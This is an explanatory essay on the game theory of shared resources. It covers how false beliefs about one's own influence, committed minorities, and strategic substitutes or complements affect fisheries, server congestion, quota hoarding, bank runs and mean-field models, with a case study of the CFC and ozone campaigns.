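Everyone else catches 91% more than a believer in every period. A single believer who switched to the maximum catch would gain about 13.6 in total payoff and leave the stock unchanged. If players could compare catches and copy those who did better, the believers would gradually disappear. In Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel's model, players see only the stock and the average catch, so they cannot make this comparison directly.

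The believers could still find the flaw in their belief from what they do see. The average catch in the example is 100% of the stock. Since nobody can take more than 105%, at least nine-tenths of the players must be taking more than 55%, and the stock is still there. A believer has to think that their own large catch would be dangerous even though other people's large catches evidently are not. The test for a BDNE allows this because it does not require players to apply what they know about others to themselves.

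Real people can also be slow to revise such beliefs. *Belief Updating, Narratives, and the Dynamics of Resource Use* (Riekhof, Kuhn and Kornek, 2026) models people who believe either that their actions affect the world (the "agency" narrative) or that the world develops on its own (the "no-agency" narrative). Its evidence from fishery management suggests that people adjust their behaviour only when new stock estimates differ from the original ones by 25%. In the model, the agency narrative leads to larger fish stocks, though harvests and profits depend on how common each narrative is and how rigidly people hold it. People with the no-agency narrative systematically overestimate their profits, and Riekhof and colleagues suggest that this may be why the narrative persists.

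Expecting to learn more about a resource can change how people use it before they learn anything. Agbo (2014), in *Strategic exploitation with learning and heterogeneous beliefs*, studies users of a renewable resource who disagree about how it will develop and expect to find out more. Among other effects, this expectation makes future payoffs more uncertain, which leads users to take less now, even though they do not think their own catch is decisive.

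### When players wrongly think they do not matter

False beliefs can also destroy a stock that correctly informed players would preserve. In the earlier example, twenty players could empty the stock in one period if they thought it might be gone tomorrow whatever they did. Nothing they saw would contradict that belief.

The collapse can also come later. Twenty such players could harvest only the regrowth for ten periods, then take the whole stock in the eleventh. If they had always considered this possible, nothing they saw would contradict their beliefs. Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel proves that every plan that empties the stock at some date is a BDNE for suitable beliefs.

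This is a weaker result than the one about believers. A believer has a definite reason to keep to the limit, and the stock survives in every outcome consistent with the belief. If players expect the worst whatever they do, they have no reason to hold back, but they also have no reason to destroy the stock and may well preserve it.

Overconfidence is more dangerous in this respect, because players who think their own effect is negligible and expect the stock to stay at its current level always take the maximum. Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel contrasts the ozone campaigns with claims that the planet is not warming, which she thinks can influence behaviour in the opposite direction.

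### Spray cans and the ozone layer

The campaign against spray cans began before the ozone hole was discovered, though Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel's account reverses the order. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could deplete the ozone layer, and the campaign followed within a few years. The National Academies' *The Ozone Layer and Ultraviolet Radiation* dates the surprise discovery of the hole to 1985, when British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by more than 40% since the 1960s.

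Spray cans were a good target because in 1974 they accounted for 61.8% of the use of the two main CFCs in the United States and 65.9% in the industrialised countries of the OECD, according to a chapter by Bohm. American use in aerosols fell before the federal ban took effect. The US Environmental Protection Agency's press release *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) puts the amount released from aerosols at 511 million pounds in 1973 and about 300 million in 1977, a drop of about 41%.

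Worldwide production also fell between 1974 and 1975. CFC-11 production fell from 369,700 to 314,100 tonnes, according to the UN climate convention's (UNFCCC) *CFC-11 Production and release data*. CFC-12 production fell from 442,800 to 381,000 tonnes, according to its *CFC-12 Production and release data*.

Consumers may have contributed to this decline, but the figures do not separate their choices from those of manufacturers. As the EPA noted, many producers had already switched to other propellants or to mechanical pumps, so shoppers might not notice any difference. The figures also do not show what consumers believed. Shoppers could have changed brands because they thought others were doing so or because they felt that others expected it. *What Drives Inaction on Climate Change* (Fallucchi, Fares and Manzoni, 2025) uses both kinds of belief to interpret the evidence on why people do or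 do not act on climate change.

The reduction in aerosols did not bring down total use for long. UNFCCC's *CFC-12 Sales by End-Use Category* (2002) gives the following figures in tonnes.

| Use of CFC-12 | 1976 | 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Aerosols | 237,275 | 114,266 |
| Refrigeration and air conditioning | 127,823 | 219,063 |
| All uses | 410,729 | About 424,700 |

Total sales reached a low of 328,039 tonnes in 1982 and then rose again, so restraint in one large use was not enough to keep them down. The table does not prove that other users took advantage of that restraint, because refrigeration might have grown just as much if nobody had given up spray cans.

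Hammitt (2009), in *The Successful International Response to Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, attributes the success to international limits on production, after national bans on spray cans had proved inadequate. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited CFCs and other ozone-depleting substances, and later amendments almost eliminated CFC production by the mid-1990s. Stratospheric concentrations of these substances peaked in the same decade. Falkner (2005) likewise calls the 1987 agreement only a partial solution and gives much of the credit to what followed.

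A small number of firms, mostly in industrial countries, made the CFCs, and governments could monitor their output. The Montreal Protocol therefore did not require hundreds of millions of consumers to believe that their choices mattered. The important decisions passed from this near-continuum of consumers to a few large players, who knew that their choices affected the total.

Consumers did not have to give up much either. The UN's environment programme (UNEP 2002) reports that people used more than 10 billion aerosol products in 2001, a record, and that fewer than 1% of those made that year contained CFCs. In the common ecosystem, believers give up part of their catch in every period and get nothing in return. Switching deodorants was a much smaller sacrifice, so the episode is weak evidence on whether a false belief could sustain a large one.

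### Is teaching such a belief deception?

Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel calls the spread of such beliefs ecological education. She also asks whether a campaign, or keeping some information confidential, could save a resource that players with complete information would destroy. She does not discuss whether this would be honest.

Each believer thinks their own catch might destroy the stock. This is false, because nothing would change if only one of them took the maximum, although the stock would be gone in the next period if they all did. A teacher can honestly tell players about this group effect, but a self-interested player can accept it and still take the maximum. The false belief about one's own catch is what changes behaviour, and a teacher who knowingly teaches it is deceiving people, even if they never find out.

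Campaigns are rarely so explicit. A leaflet by NRDC, an American environmental group, told readers that individual consumers could do several things to protect the ozone layer. This could mean that many consumers together can protect it, which is true, or that each can do so alone, which is doubtful. A campaigner who chooses such wording so that readers will believe the second is still misleading them, but one who has never noticed the difference is not.

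One defence of the deception is that the believers benefit from it. If they all learned the truth and acted on it, they would lose everything, so each would prefer that all of them believe rather than none. Victims of fraud would usually be better off if the fraud failed. But people outside the group gain more and give up nothing, and no believer agreed to hold back for their sake. The arrangement also depends on secrecy, because a believer who learns how it works no longer has a selfish reason to hold back.

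In a real population each person has some effect on the stock, and a campaign could tell people how much. Suppose there are a million players, 100,000 of whom take 55% while the rest take 105%. If one of the 100,000 switches to the maximum, next period's stock is 0.001% smaller. At a discount rate of 5%, this lowers the player's future payoff by about 0.0002, but the player gains 0.65 today. A selfish player who knows this has almost no reason to hold back. But the other players also lose about 0.0002 each, or roughly 200 in total. Anyone who gives a stranger's welfare even a hundredth of the weight of their own therefore has a good reason to hold back, and the campaign doesn't have to deceive them.

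## When other players offset a minority and when they amplify it

In the common ecosystem, the believers' restraint had its full effect because everyone else was already taking the maximum. In most shared-resource games, the other players can respond to a minority's restraint. They offset part of its effect if they take more, and amplify it if they take less too.

### The multiplier

Suppose a share ν of a continuum of players always uses an amount b of the resource. Each of the others uses a + s·x, where x is the average use across all players and a and s are fixed numbers. The slope s is negative if choices are strategic substitutes and positive if they are strategic complements. The average then satisfies

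x = νb + (1−ν)(a + s·x).

Without the minority, the average is x₀ = a/(1−s). If the minority switches to b while the others carry on as before, the average moves by ν(b − x₀). This is the direct effect. But the others react to the new average, and their reaction moves it again. Solving for the final average gives

x − x₀ = ν(b − x₀) · 1/(1 − (1−ν)s).

The last factor is the multiplier. The table shows what happens when 5% of players switch to b = 1 and the average starts at 0.5, so the direct effect is 0.025.

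| Slope s | Multiplier | Final average |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.17 | 0.504 |
| −0.8 | 0.57 | 0.514 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.525 |
| 0.8 | 4.2 | 0.604 |
| 1 | 20 | 1 |

With s = 0.8, the other players first add 0.019 to the direct effect, then another 0.014 in response to their own increase, and so on until the average has risen by 0.104. With s = −0.8, they first offset 0.019 of the direct effect, which is too much, and then correct this by smaller and smaller amounts. With s = −5, each correction would be larger than the last, so players reach the equilibrium only if they foresee one another's reactions.

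In this linear model, substitutes can shrink a minority's effect almost to nothing but never reverse it. Complements amplify the effect, and at s = 1, where each of the others copies the average, a committed minority of any size eventually brings everyone to b.

The twenty-player version of the common ecosystem fits the formula. With a discount rate of 5%, each player in equilibrium takes as much as will be left in the next period. As a share of the current stock, that is 1.05 − x, so s = −1. Suppose two of the twenty take only 5%. If the other eighteen kept taking 52.5%, the stock left after one period would rise from 52.5% to 57.25%. Instead, the eighteen raise their catch to 55%, which offsets nearly half of that increase and leaves 55% of the stock.

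A limit on what each player can take protects a restrained minority from the others' response. With a thousand players the slope is −50, and judging by the slope alone, the others would cancel almost all of the minority's effect. But they were already taking 102.9% of the stock and cannot go beyond 105%. If a tenth of the players cut back to 5%, the stock left after one period rises from 2.1% to 10%, and about four-fifths of the direct effect survives.

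### When the others cancel everything

Users of two servers, A and B, can cancel a minority's effect completely. The users' total load is 1. If x goes to A and y to B, the delay is x on A and y + 0.2 on B. Users switch to the faster server, so the loads settle at 0.6 on A and 0.4 on B, where both delays are 0.6.

Suppose some users wrongly believe that B is down, so they all use A. As A slows down, informed users move to B until the delays are equal again. If 30% of users are misinformed, A carries those 30% and another 30% who are informed, and every user still waits 0.6. An operator who looked only at loads and delays could not tell that anyone was misinformed.

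The offset is complete because informed users are indifferent between the servers in equilibrium, so even the slightest difference in delay makes them switch. It fails only when no informed users are left on A, which happens once more than 60% of all users are misinformed. At 70%, misinformed users wait 0.7 and informed users wait 0.5.

The opposite mistake can even help. Each user who joins a server slows down everyone else on it, and users ignore this when they choose. The average delay would be lowest, at 0.595, with loads of 0.55 on A and 0.45 on B. A false belief that A is down has no effect until more than 40% of users hold it. It then reduces the average delay, most of all at 45%, and does more harm than good beyond 50%. Those who hold it pay for the improvement, since at 45% they wait 0.65 and the others wait 0.55. (Deliberately false reports about congestion come up in a later section.)

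Altruistic users, who choose the server where they add least to the total delay, would also all use B until its load reached 0.45. Any additional altruists would then split between the servers to keep B's load at that level, whereas users with a false belief would keep choosing B.

Sharma and Williamson (2009), in *Stackelberg thresholds in network routing games or the value of altruism*, study how large such a group has to be. They suppose that an administrator controls part of the traffic and everyone else responds selfishly, and they look for the smallest controlled share that can make the outcome strictly better than the Nash equilibrium. With these two servers the threshold is 40%, so an administrator with 39% of the traffic cannot improve on the equilibrium, however it routes that traffic.

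Beyond the threshold, the effect grows gradually. *A Hydraulic Approach to Equilibria of Resource Selection Games* (Gonczarowski and Tennenholtz, 2016) studies a continuum of players, each of whom can use only certain resources, just as the misinformed users consider only server A. It proves that each resource has the same cost in every Nash equilibrium. If delays vary continuously with load, they therefore also vary continuously with the size of the misinformed group, because a limit of equilibria is itself an equilibrium and has only one possible set of delays. In the example, the delay on A is 0.6 or ν, whichever is larger.

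Gonczarowski and Tennenholtz also prove that no group of players could all gain by switching resources together. The players in the common ecosystem could all gain by taking less together, but users of the two servers have a fixed amount of work to place.

#### Routes with several links

Matters are more complicated when users choose a route through a network instead of a single server. A network is series-parallel if it can be built from single links by joining smaller networks end to end or side by side. The two servers are the simplest case. *Playing the Wrong Game* (Meir and Parkes, 2016) shows that on such networks, users of one kind never wait longer than they would if everyone were like them, whatever the others do, even if the others are trying to cause delays. In the example, informed users never wait more than 0.6, though the misinformed may.

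Other networks give less protection. The Braess network has two parallel routes of two links each, with a shortcut between their midpoints. Meir and Parkes prove that other users' behaviour in this network can, at worst, leave a group as badly off as if everyone were like them and traffic had doubled. In more tangled networks the traffic multiplier may be three or more, and they show that the bound is tight. They also cite examples in which a negligible number of malicious drivers harms the other drivers, and some in which it unexpectedly helps them.

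Whether altruists reduce congestion also depends on the network. In *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, Hill and Brown (2024) find that they do on series-parallel networks but can make it worse on some others.

### Alarm about a fishery

Server users can respond to a delay as soon as they see it, but people who fish have to weigh today's catch against an uncertain future, and they may disagree about the risks. *Common pool resource management and risk perceptions* (Mavi and Quérou, 2022) models a fish stock that may change permanently, for example because an ocean current shuts down. After the change, fish are scarcer and each catch is worth less. Some users accept the scientific consensus on how likely the change is, while others overestimate or underestimate the risk and never revise their view. Unlike the believers in the previous section, none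 of these users thinks that their own catch affects the risk.

In their equilibrium, each user takes a share w/(1+S) of the stock, where w is a weight that depends on what that user believes about the risk and S is the sum of everyone's weights. A lone user with a weight of 1 takes half the stock. A hundred such users take 1/101 each and leave 1/101 to breed.

Suppose alarm about the future halves the weight of ten of the hundred players, so that S falls to 95. The ten each cut their catch from 0.99% of the stock to 0.52%. The other ninety each increase theirs from 0.99% to 1.04%, taking about 99% of the fish the ten spared. The total catch falls only from 99.01% of the stock to 98.96%.

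This is close to full offset, so the ten barely change the total catch. But so little of the stock was left to begin with that this small change increases the fish left in the sea by 5%.

Alarm can also make people catch more. Mavi and Quérou find that if fish are worth much more before the change than after it, users who overestimate the risk catch more now, while the fish are still valuable. If no one else is mistaken about the risk, users who follow the science respond by catching less. In both cases, the total catch moves in the same direction as the mistaken group's catch, so the other users offset only part of the change.

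When some users overestimate the risk and others underestimate it, they push the total catch in opposite directions, and the relative size of the two groups determines whether it rises or falls. Users who follow the science may catch more as views begin to diverge, then less as views diverge further. The number of users who follow the science affects how much the total catch changes, but not whether it rises or falls.

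### Hoarding and bank runs

When players' actions are complements, a small difference in the size of a minority can completely change the outcome. Suppose the members of a large organisation share a monthly quota of API calls and can reserve calls in advance. When members see others hoarding reservations, they worry that nothing will be left for them. Each member starts hoarding too once the share of hoarders reaches that member's threshold, and these thresholds are spread evenly from 5% to 65%.

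A committed minority takes the same action whatever the others do. If 5% of the members are committed hoarders, they do not exceed anyone else's threshold and hoarding stays at 5%. If 6% are committed, the members with thresholds between 5% and 6% start hoarding too, which brings the total to 7.6%. That exceeds more members' thresholds, and over the following rounds the total rises to 10%, 14%, 20%, 29%, 44%, 67% and finally 100%.

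In this example the critical mass, the smallest minority that moves the whole population, is just above 5%. An operator who saw 5% of members hoarding without consequence might reasonably expect one more per cent to make little difference. In the two-server example, a small minority also has no effect, but delays change gradually once the minority is large enough. A later section describes experiments that test for a critical mass among language models.

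The outcome depends on how closely packed the thresholds are. If half of the other members never hoard and the rest have the same thresholds as before, each extra percentage point of hoarding brings in less than one more, and the process dies out. This is the multiplier again, with a slope of 0.83. Committed hoarders who make up 6% then raise the total to only 9.6%. In the original example, everyone joins because the slope is 1.67, which is above 1.

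Hoarding is also much harder to stop than to start. Once everyone hoards, the original 6% would continue even if they lost their commitment, because the total is above every member's threshold, including theirs. A committed group that refuses to hoard would have to exceed 35% of the members before anyone else stopped. With 36%, hoarding would disappear, but only after about 25 rounds.

Bank runs follow a similar logic. Suppose a bank owes its depositors 100, holds 20 in cash and has lent out the other 80. If it sells a loan early, it recovers only half the loan's value. If at most 20% of depositors withdraw, the bank can pay the rest in full later. If 30% withdraw, it has to sell loans worth 20 to raise the missing 10. That leaves loans worth 60 to cover the 70 it still owes, so a depositor who expects this has reason to withdraw too.

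A rumour that a sound bank is failing does no damage if 15% of depositors believe it and the others stay calm. If 25% believe it, the others do better to withdraw too, and the bank fails, which makes the rumour a self-verifying belief.

Even without a rumour, the other depositors might run because each expects the rest to. A sound bank therefore has two equilibria, one where nobody runs and one where everybody does, and a large enough minority eliminates the good one. The quota also has two equilibria, nobody hoarding and everybody hoarding, until some members commit themselves.

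### Experiments with mistaken minorities

Economists have studied the same contrast in markets where "sophisticated" people form accurate expectations and "naive" people do not. John Haltiwanger and Michael Waldman developed the theory in *Rational Expectations and the Limits of Rationality* (1985) and *Limited Rationality and Strategic Complements* (1989). In the later paper, naive people have a disproportionate effect on the outcome when choices are complements, because sophisticated people have a reason to partly imitate them. When choices are substitutes, sophisticated people do the opposite of what naive people do, which weakens the influence of the naive.

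Suppose the equilibrium price falls from 25 to 12.5, but half of a large population of sellers, the naive ones, still expect the old price. Each seller's best price is 12.5 plus s times the amount by which they expect the average price to exceed 12.5. With s = 0.8, the naive sellers charge 22.5. The sophisticated sellers anticipate this and charge 19.2, so the average is 8.3 above equilibrium. With s = −0.8, the naive sellers charge 2.5 and the sophisticated sellers charge 15.4 to compensate, so the average is 3.6 below equilibrium. If the sophisticated sellers had simply charged 12.5, the average would have been 5 away from equilibrium in both cases.

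*Forecasting the Forecasts of Others* (Bomfim, 1996) extended the theory to a model of a whole economy in which firms' production decisions are complements. In that model, even a minority that forecast by a rule of thumb significantly affected the aggregate.

Fehr and Tyran (2007), in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction*, tested the idea in a laboratory with 76 students at the University of Zurich, who played in groups of four for 30 periods. In each period, each student chose a price from 1 to 30 and stated what they expected the others' average price to be. Ten groups played a version with complements, in which the best price rose with the others' average. Nine played a version with substitutes, in which it fell at the same rate. Both versions had the same equilibrium and the same payoff loss from a given mistake.

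After 15 periods they halved the money supply, which lowered the average equilibrium price from 25 to 12.5. They told everyone about the change beforehand and gave them new payoff tables, so fully rational players would have moved to the new price at once.

| | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Average price in the first period after the change | 6.6 above equilibrium | 1.2 below equilibrium |
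| Average expectation in that period | 8.0 above equilibrium | 0.9 above equilibrium |
| Players choosing exactly the equilibrium price in the first two periods | 23% | 67% |
| Periods in which prices differed significantly from equilibrium | 8 | 0 |

In both versions the students responded well to what they expected, so the difference came from their expectations. Further treatments suggested that some students judged their earnings in nominal terms, without allowing for the fall in prices, and that some stayed too close to the price they were used to. When Fehr and Tyran gave other groups payoff tables in real terms, which removed the first problem, groups with complements took four periods to reach equilibrium, while groups with substitutes still reached it immediately.

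Fehr and Tyran also simulated groups with fixed numbers of naive players, who expect the last period's average to continue. When all four players are naive, prices settle in the twelfth period after the change under both substitutes and complements. When one of the four is instead a sophisticated player who anticipates the others, prices settle in the third period under substitutes but only in the eleventh under complements.

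The real groups differed even more than a fixed mix of players would explain. The simulation reproduces the observed prices with one naive player in four under substitutes, but only with four in four under complements after the first period. This is probably because substitutes make naive expectations easier to notice. In one mix of players that Fehr and Tyran calculate, a naive player misjudges the others' average by 17 under substitutes and by 2 under complements. People learn more from large errors, so substitutes reduce both the effect of mistakes and their number.

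Part of the difference may come from the design of the payoff tables. *The Effects of Focal Points and the Strategic Environment* reports a 2018 experiment that changed which entries in the tables stood out. The change reduced the gap in initial price adjustment between the two versions by 59%. The rest of the gap seems to exist because participants with substitutes saw fewer strategies as viable.

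These experiments are good evidence that the direction of others' responses matters, but weaker evidence of how small a minority can be and still have an effect. The groups had four people, so one person was a quarter of the population, and nobody was committed to a mistake. The equilibrium was also the best outcome for the whole group, whereas in a commons it may be the worst.

### Which kind of resource is it?

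Choices tend to be substitutes when heavy use makes a resource less attractive right away and players have somewhere else to go. On a server, heavy use creates queues. In a fishery, a large catch by others lowers the price of fish and makes the remaining ones harder to find. Other players offset a minority more when they learn quickly about changes in total use and can adjust easily, and less when they are already taking as much as they can.

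Players' choices tend to be complements when others take whatever a player leaves before that player can come back for it. Each player then has more reason to hurry if the others are hurrying. Rules can create the same pressure, for instance if an authority bases future quotas on past use or has too few inspectors to punish widespread overuse.

People's attitudes matter as well as the resource. Fehr and Tyran point out that many people cooperate if others do, so cooperation is a complement even where the material payoffs don't make it one. In their pilot experiments, players could earn more by jointly keeping prices up, and they tried so hard to do this that prices adjusted very slowly. They then redesigned the game to remove this motive. In a real commons the motive remains, and a restrained minority may inspire some people to hold back too, while others take advantage of it.

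The same choice can also change from a substitute into a complement. *Belief Diversity and Cooperation* (Lukyanov and Li, 2025) analyses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a partner may be an honest person who always cooperates. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperating partner gets b, which is more than 1, but loses m as a moral penalty if that partner turns out to be honest. A player who cooperates with a defector suffers a loss whose size only the cooperator knows.

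If a self-interested partner becomes more likely to cooperate, defection becomes more tempting, because defecting against a cooperator gains b − 1. Cooperation also becomes safer, because the player is less likely to suffer the loss. Players with little trust cooperate only if their possible loss is small. For those on the borderline, temptation therefore matters more than safety, so the choices are substitutes. As trust rises, players with more to lose start to cooperate, and safety matters more to them. The switch happens when a player believes the chance that the partner is honest is (b−1)/m, which is 4% when b = 3 and m = 50.

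Encouraging trust can therefore backfire. If one player's trust is below the switching point and the other's is above it, and both know this, making the trusting player more trusting leads the distrustful one to cooperate less. Lukyanov and Li also compare pairs who share a known level of trust with pairs who cannot tell how much their partner trusts them. In the case they solve in full, this uncertainty reduces cooperation when trust is low and increases it when trust is fairly high. Their main results concern two players who matter a great deal to each other, so the results do not carry over directly to a continuum of players.

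A pool of API calls can involve both kinds of response at once. When the service is busy, users with less urgent work put it off, which makes their choices substitutes. But when a shared monthly quota is running low, heavy use by some users leads others to bring their work forward, which makes their choices complements. An operator could test which response is stronger by pausing a random group of users for a day and watching whether the rest use more or less. Giving each user a separate monthly allowance removes the reason to rush but not the congestion, so choices near the end of the month become substitutes.

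## Mean-field models with a minority that reasons differently

The multiplier shows where a population settles after a minority changes its behaviour, but the benefits of many decisions about a shared resource take years to arrive. A fisher who buys a larger boat has to guess how many fish will be left in ten years, which depends on how many boats the others buy. Mean-field games, which two teams of mathematicians introduced in 2006 and 2007, model such decisions. The name comes from physics, where a mean field replaces the separate forces between many particles with their average.

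### The individual and the population

Each player in a mean-field game has a private state, such as the number of nets they own, and chooses an action in every period t from 0 to T. Write m_t for the distribution of all players over these states. Suppose a player knows the whole path m_0, m_1, …, m_T. The player then picks a policy π, which gives an action for every state and period, to maximise the expected value of

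Σ R(x_t, a_t, m_t)/(1+r)^t,

where R is the payoff in one period, x_t the player's state, a_t the action and r the discount rate. Players solve this problem by working backwards from the last period.

Now suppose everyone follows π. If P(x′ | x, a, m) is the probability of moving from state x to state x′, the population changes according to

m_{t+1}(x′) = Σ_x m_t(x)·P(x′ | x, π_t(x), m_t).

This calculation runs forwards from the starting distribution. In a mean-field equilibrium, π is the best policy given the path, and π produces that path. If the players share a stock, the path includes the stock's level in each period, because no single player can change that level.

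For example, suppose every fisher owns one net and can order a second for tomorrow. The cost of the second net depends on the fisher's boat, and costs are spread evenly from 0 to 2. Tomorrow each net will earn 4 − 2n, where n is the average number of nets per fisher. If fishers expect n to be 1.2, they expect a net to earn 1.6. The 80% whose cost is below that order a second, so n turns out to be 1.8. The expected and actual n match only at 1.5, where a net earns 1 and half the fishers order a second.

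With a single period and no private states, a mean-field game is the static continuum game from earlier sections. *Solving Infinite-Player Games with Player-to-Strategy Networks* (2025) credits Rath (1992) with a simple proof that such games have equilibria without randomisation when payoffs depend only on a player's own action and the average. Private states link a player's decisions across periods. Negligible players who share only a common stock can treat each period separately, but a fisher deciding whether to buy a net today has to weigh its price against later earnings.

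How much this matters depends on how far ahead players look. Yoshioka, Tsujimura and Tanaka (2025), in *Non-exchangeable evolutionary and mean field games and their applications*, note that as the discount rate becomes large, a mean-field game can turn into an evolutionary game, in which players react only to the present. In their simulations of a commons with many types of player, the discount rate affects how the types sort themselves into groups.

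In mean-field control, a planner chooses one policy for everybody and accounts for its effect on the path. In the example, the planner would buy no second nets. Each fisher would then earn 2, compared with an average of 1.25 in equilibrium after paying for the nets.

### Where a false belief can enter

A player in a mean-field game can be wrong about the stock, about the population's path or about their own influence. Suppose 10% of the fishers hold one of these beliefs:

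- Fish will be so scarce tomorrow that a net will earn nothing.
- Everyone else will buy a second net, so n will be 2.
- The average number of nets rises by one if they themselves buy one.

Each belief leads all of the 10% to keep a single net. In response, the share of the others who buy a second net rises from 50% to 52.6%, and n falls from 1.5 to 1.474. The next day, each net earns 1.05, which contradicts the first two beliefs. Nothing contradicts the belief about influence, because those who hold it never bought the second net that would have tested it.

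*Mean Field Games without Rational Expectations* (2025) studies false beliefs about the path in games where the population affects players only through a few numbers, such as prices. Players with rational expectations would foresee these numbers correctly, but here they forecast some other path, possibly based on past prices, and can revise the forecast as new prices arrive. Their actions still determine the actual path.

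With only two players, a player's belief about their own influence can be a conjecture about how the other will respond. *Steering Noncooperative Games Through Conjecture Design* (2025) includes a two-player commons in which the players take a third each in the Nash equilibrium but would do better with a quarter each, the same shares as in the Cournot market described earlier. If the payoff is the amount taken times what remains, a player who expects the other to match any change in use will choose a quarter. If both do so, each sees the other take a quarter, as expected.

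### Two kinds of mixed equilibrium

Field studies have found many commons that people share without destroying them. A model in which all players are purely selfish and individually negligible cannot easily explain this, so *Cooperation, Competition, and Common Pool Resources in Mean Field Games* (Dayanıklı and Laurière, 2025) combines mean-field games with mean-field control in two ways.

In the mixed-population model, some players are cooperative and the rest are not. Each non-cooperative player takes the whole population's path as given. The cooperative players choose a joint policy that is best for their group, given what the non-cooperative players do. In equilibrium, neither the group nor any non-cooperative player can gain by changing policy.

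In their mixed-individual model, all players are the same, but each is partly cooperative. When players calculate what will happen to the resource, they replace the population's average effort with

λ·(the population's average) + (1−λ)·(their own average).

This is an ordinary mean-field game when λ = 1 and mean-field control when λ = 0. Dayanıklı and Laurière call 1−λ the level of altruism.

They also describe altruistic players as seeing their own effect on the system more clearly. In a continuum of players that effect is zero, so a selfish player who reasoned this way would be mistaken. The same equations can therefore describe altruists with accurate beliefs or selfish players with a false one. If everyone holds the false belief to the same degree, it is also self-verifying, because all players have the same average effort in equilibrium. The formula then gives the true average for any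 λ, and the stock develops as the players predicted.

*Inverse Learning of the Altruism and Cost Level in Mixed-Individual Mean Field Games* (2026) studies how a regulator could infer λ from players' equilibrium behaviour, since λ affects how they respond to a charge for using the resource. Altruism and the false belief lead to the same behaviour, so the estimate could not distinguish them. The difference would matter if players later learned how little influence they have, because altruists would have no reason to change their behaviour.

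### Why a small cooperative group achieves so little

A static example shows the size of these effects. Each player chooses an effort a and receives

a(1 − m) − a²/2,

where m is now the average effort. The more effort others put in, the less each unit of a player's own effort brings in. A player who takes m as given chooses a = 1 − m, so independent players settle at m = 1/2 and earn 0.125 each. A planner who sets everyone's effort maximises m(1 − m) − m²/2. The best choice is m = 1/3, which gives each player 0.167.

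Now suppose 10% of the players form a cooperative group, as in a mixed-population equilibrium. If members choose b and outsiders choose a, a member receives

b(1 − 0.1b − 0.9a) − b²/2.

The best b for the group is (1 − m)/1.1, while outsiders choose 1 − m. Members therefore put in 9% less effort than outsiders, and the average falls only to 0.498. This drop covers 1.4% of the distance from the independent outcome to the planner's.

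The shift is small because a member's effort harms all players, but the group counts only the tenth of the harm that falls on its own members. Its members therefore cut back only slightly, and they are only a tenth of the population. Outsiders then raise their effort, which offsets nearly half of the reduction. For a small group with population share ν, the shift is about ν²/4, so doubling the group's size roughly quadruples the shift. Even when half the population cooperates, the average falls only to 0.455.

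A tenth of the players can have a larger effect if they reason in other ways.

| What the 10% do | Their effort | Others' effort | Average effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise their own payoff | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Maximise their group's payoff | 0.457 | 0.502 | 0.498 |
| Choose what would be best if everyone did the same | 0.333 | 0.509 | 0.491 |
| Believe the average moves one for one with their own effort | 0.256 | 0.513 | 0.487 |
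| Maximise the total payoff of all players | 0.048 | 0.524 | 0.476 |
| Put in no effort | 0 | 0.526 | 0.474 |

Players who choose what would be best if everyone did the same behave like the cooperative players in an earlier model by Carmona and colleagues. Those players follow the plan for a fully cooperative population even though others do not. Dayanıklı and Laurière instead let the group adapt to the actual mix of players, so it is more realistic about the others but, in this example, holds back less. If the group also foresaw how outsiders would respond to it, it would hold back even less, and the average would be 0.499.

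False beliefs about influence have about five and a half times the effect of group cooperation here, but the believers earn 0.099 each, compared with 0.125 if nobody held the belief. The others earn 0.131. Members of the cooperative group, by contrast, gain about 0.0001 each from their restraint, though outsiders gain 11 times as much.

If every player is 10% altruistic in the sense of the mixed-individual model, the average effort is 0.476. A minority of 10% who maximise everyone's payoff can achieve the same average, but they have to give up nearly all their effort, and their payoff falls to 0.024. The average payoff is higher when everyone is partly altruistic (0.136) than with the altruistic minority (0.126), because costs rise with the square of effort and it is therefore more efficient to spread the restraint evenly.

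### A fishery with some cooperative fishers

Dayanıklı and Laurière apply their two models to a fish stock K that changes continuously over time:

dK/dt = rK(1 − K) − KX,

where r is now the growth rate of the stock and X is the fishers' average effort. The stock equals 1 when nobody fishes. Fishers pay for their effort and also for changing it, for example because they have to hire crew or refit boats. The price of fish falls as the total catch rises. Cooperative fishers therefore have two reasons to hold back, to save fish and to keep the price up. The planner in this model maximises the fishers' profits and ignores consumers.

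In Dayanıklı and Laurière's simulations, the growth rate is 0.75, the stock starts at 0.7 and average effort starts at 1. If the fishers kept their effort at 1, the stock would fall to about 0.11 over the four simulated time units. Holding the stock at 0.5 would require an effort of 0.375. Following a report by the conservation group WWF, they treat 0.3 as the level at which fishery managers should become concerned. The stock falls below 0.3 when all fishers are independent, and stays around 0.5 under mean-field control.

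| Level of cooperation | Every fisher is altruistic to this degree | This share of fishers is fully cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Falls below 0.3 | Falls below 0.3 |
| 30% | Stays above | Falls below 0.3 |
| 50% | Stays above | Falls below 0.3 |
| 70% | Stays above | Stays above |
| 100% | Stays above | Stays above |

The stock rises steadily with the level of cooperation in both models, but having a group of cooperative fishers protects it less than having every fisher be partly altruistic. When 70% of fishers cooperate, the other 30% increase their effort, and the cooperative fishers cut back further to protect the stock. Dayanıklı and Laurière attribute the difference between the models to this free riding by the noncooperative fishers.

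The static example suggests another cause. Cooperative fishers in the mixed-population model care only about one another, whereas the partly altruistic fishers act as if everyone would follow their example. If the cooperative minority instead counts everyone's payoff, the two models give the same average effort in the static game, even though outsiders still offset part of the minority's restraint.

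Dayanıklı and Laurière conclude that cooperation "even in small proportions" can significantly reduce overuse. Their results support this for a small degree of altruism in everyone, but not for a small cooperative minority. The smallest such minority they simulate is 30%, and it does not keep the stock above the level of concern.

The simulations also end at a fixed date, after which remaining fish have no value in the model. Even a planner has some reason to run the stock down before then, so the results are a poor guide to whether the stock would last. Dayanıklı and Laurière prove that each model has exactly one equilibrium if the period is short enough, and under suitable conditions they can extend the result by joining short periods together.

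### When a large population behaves like a continuum

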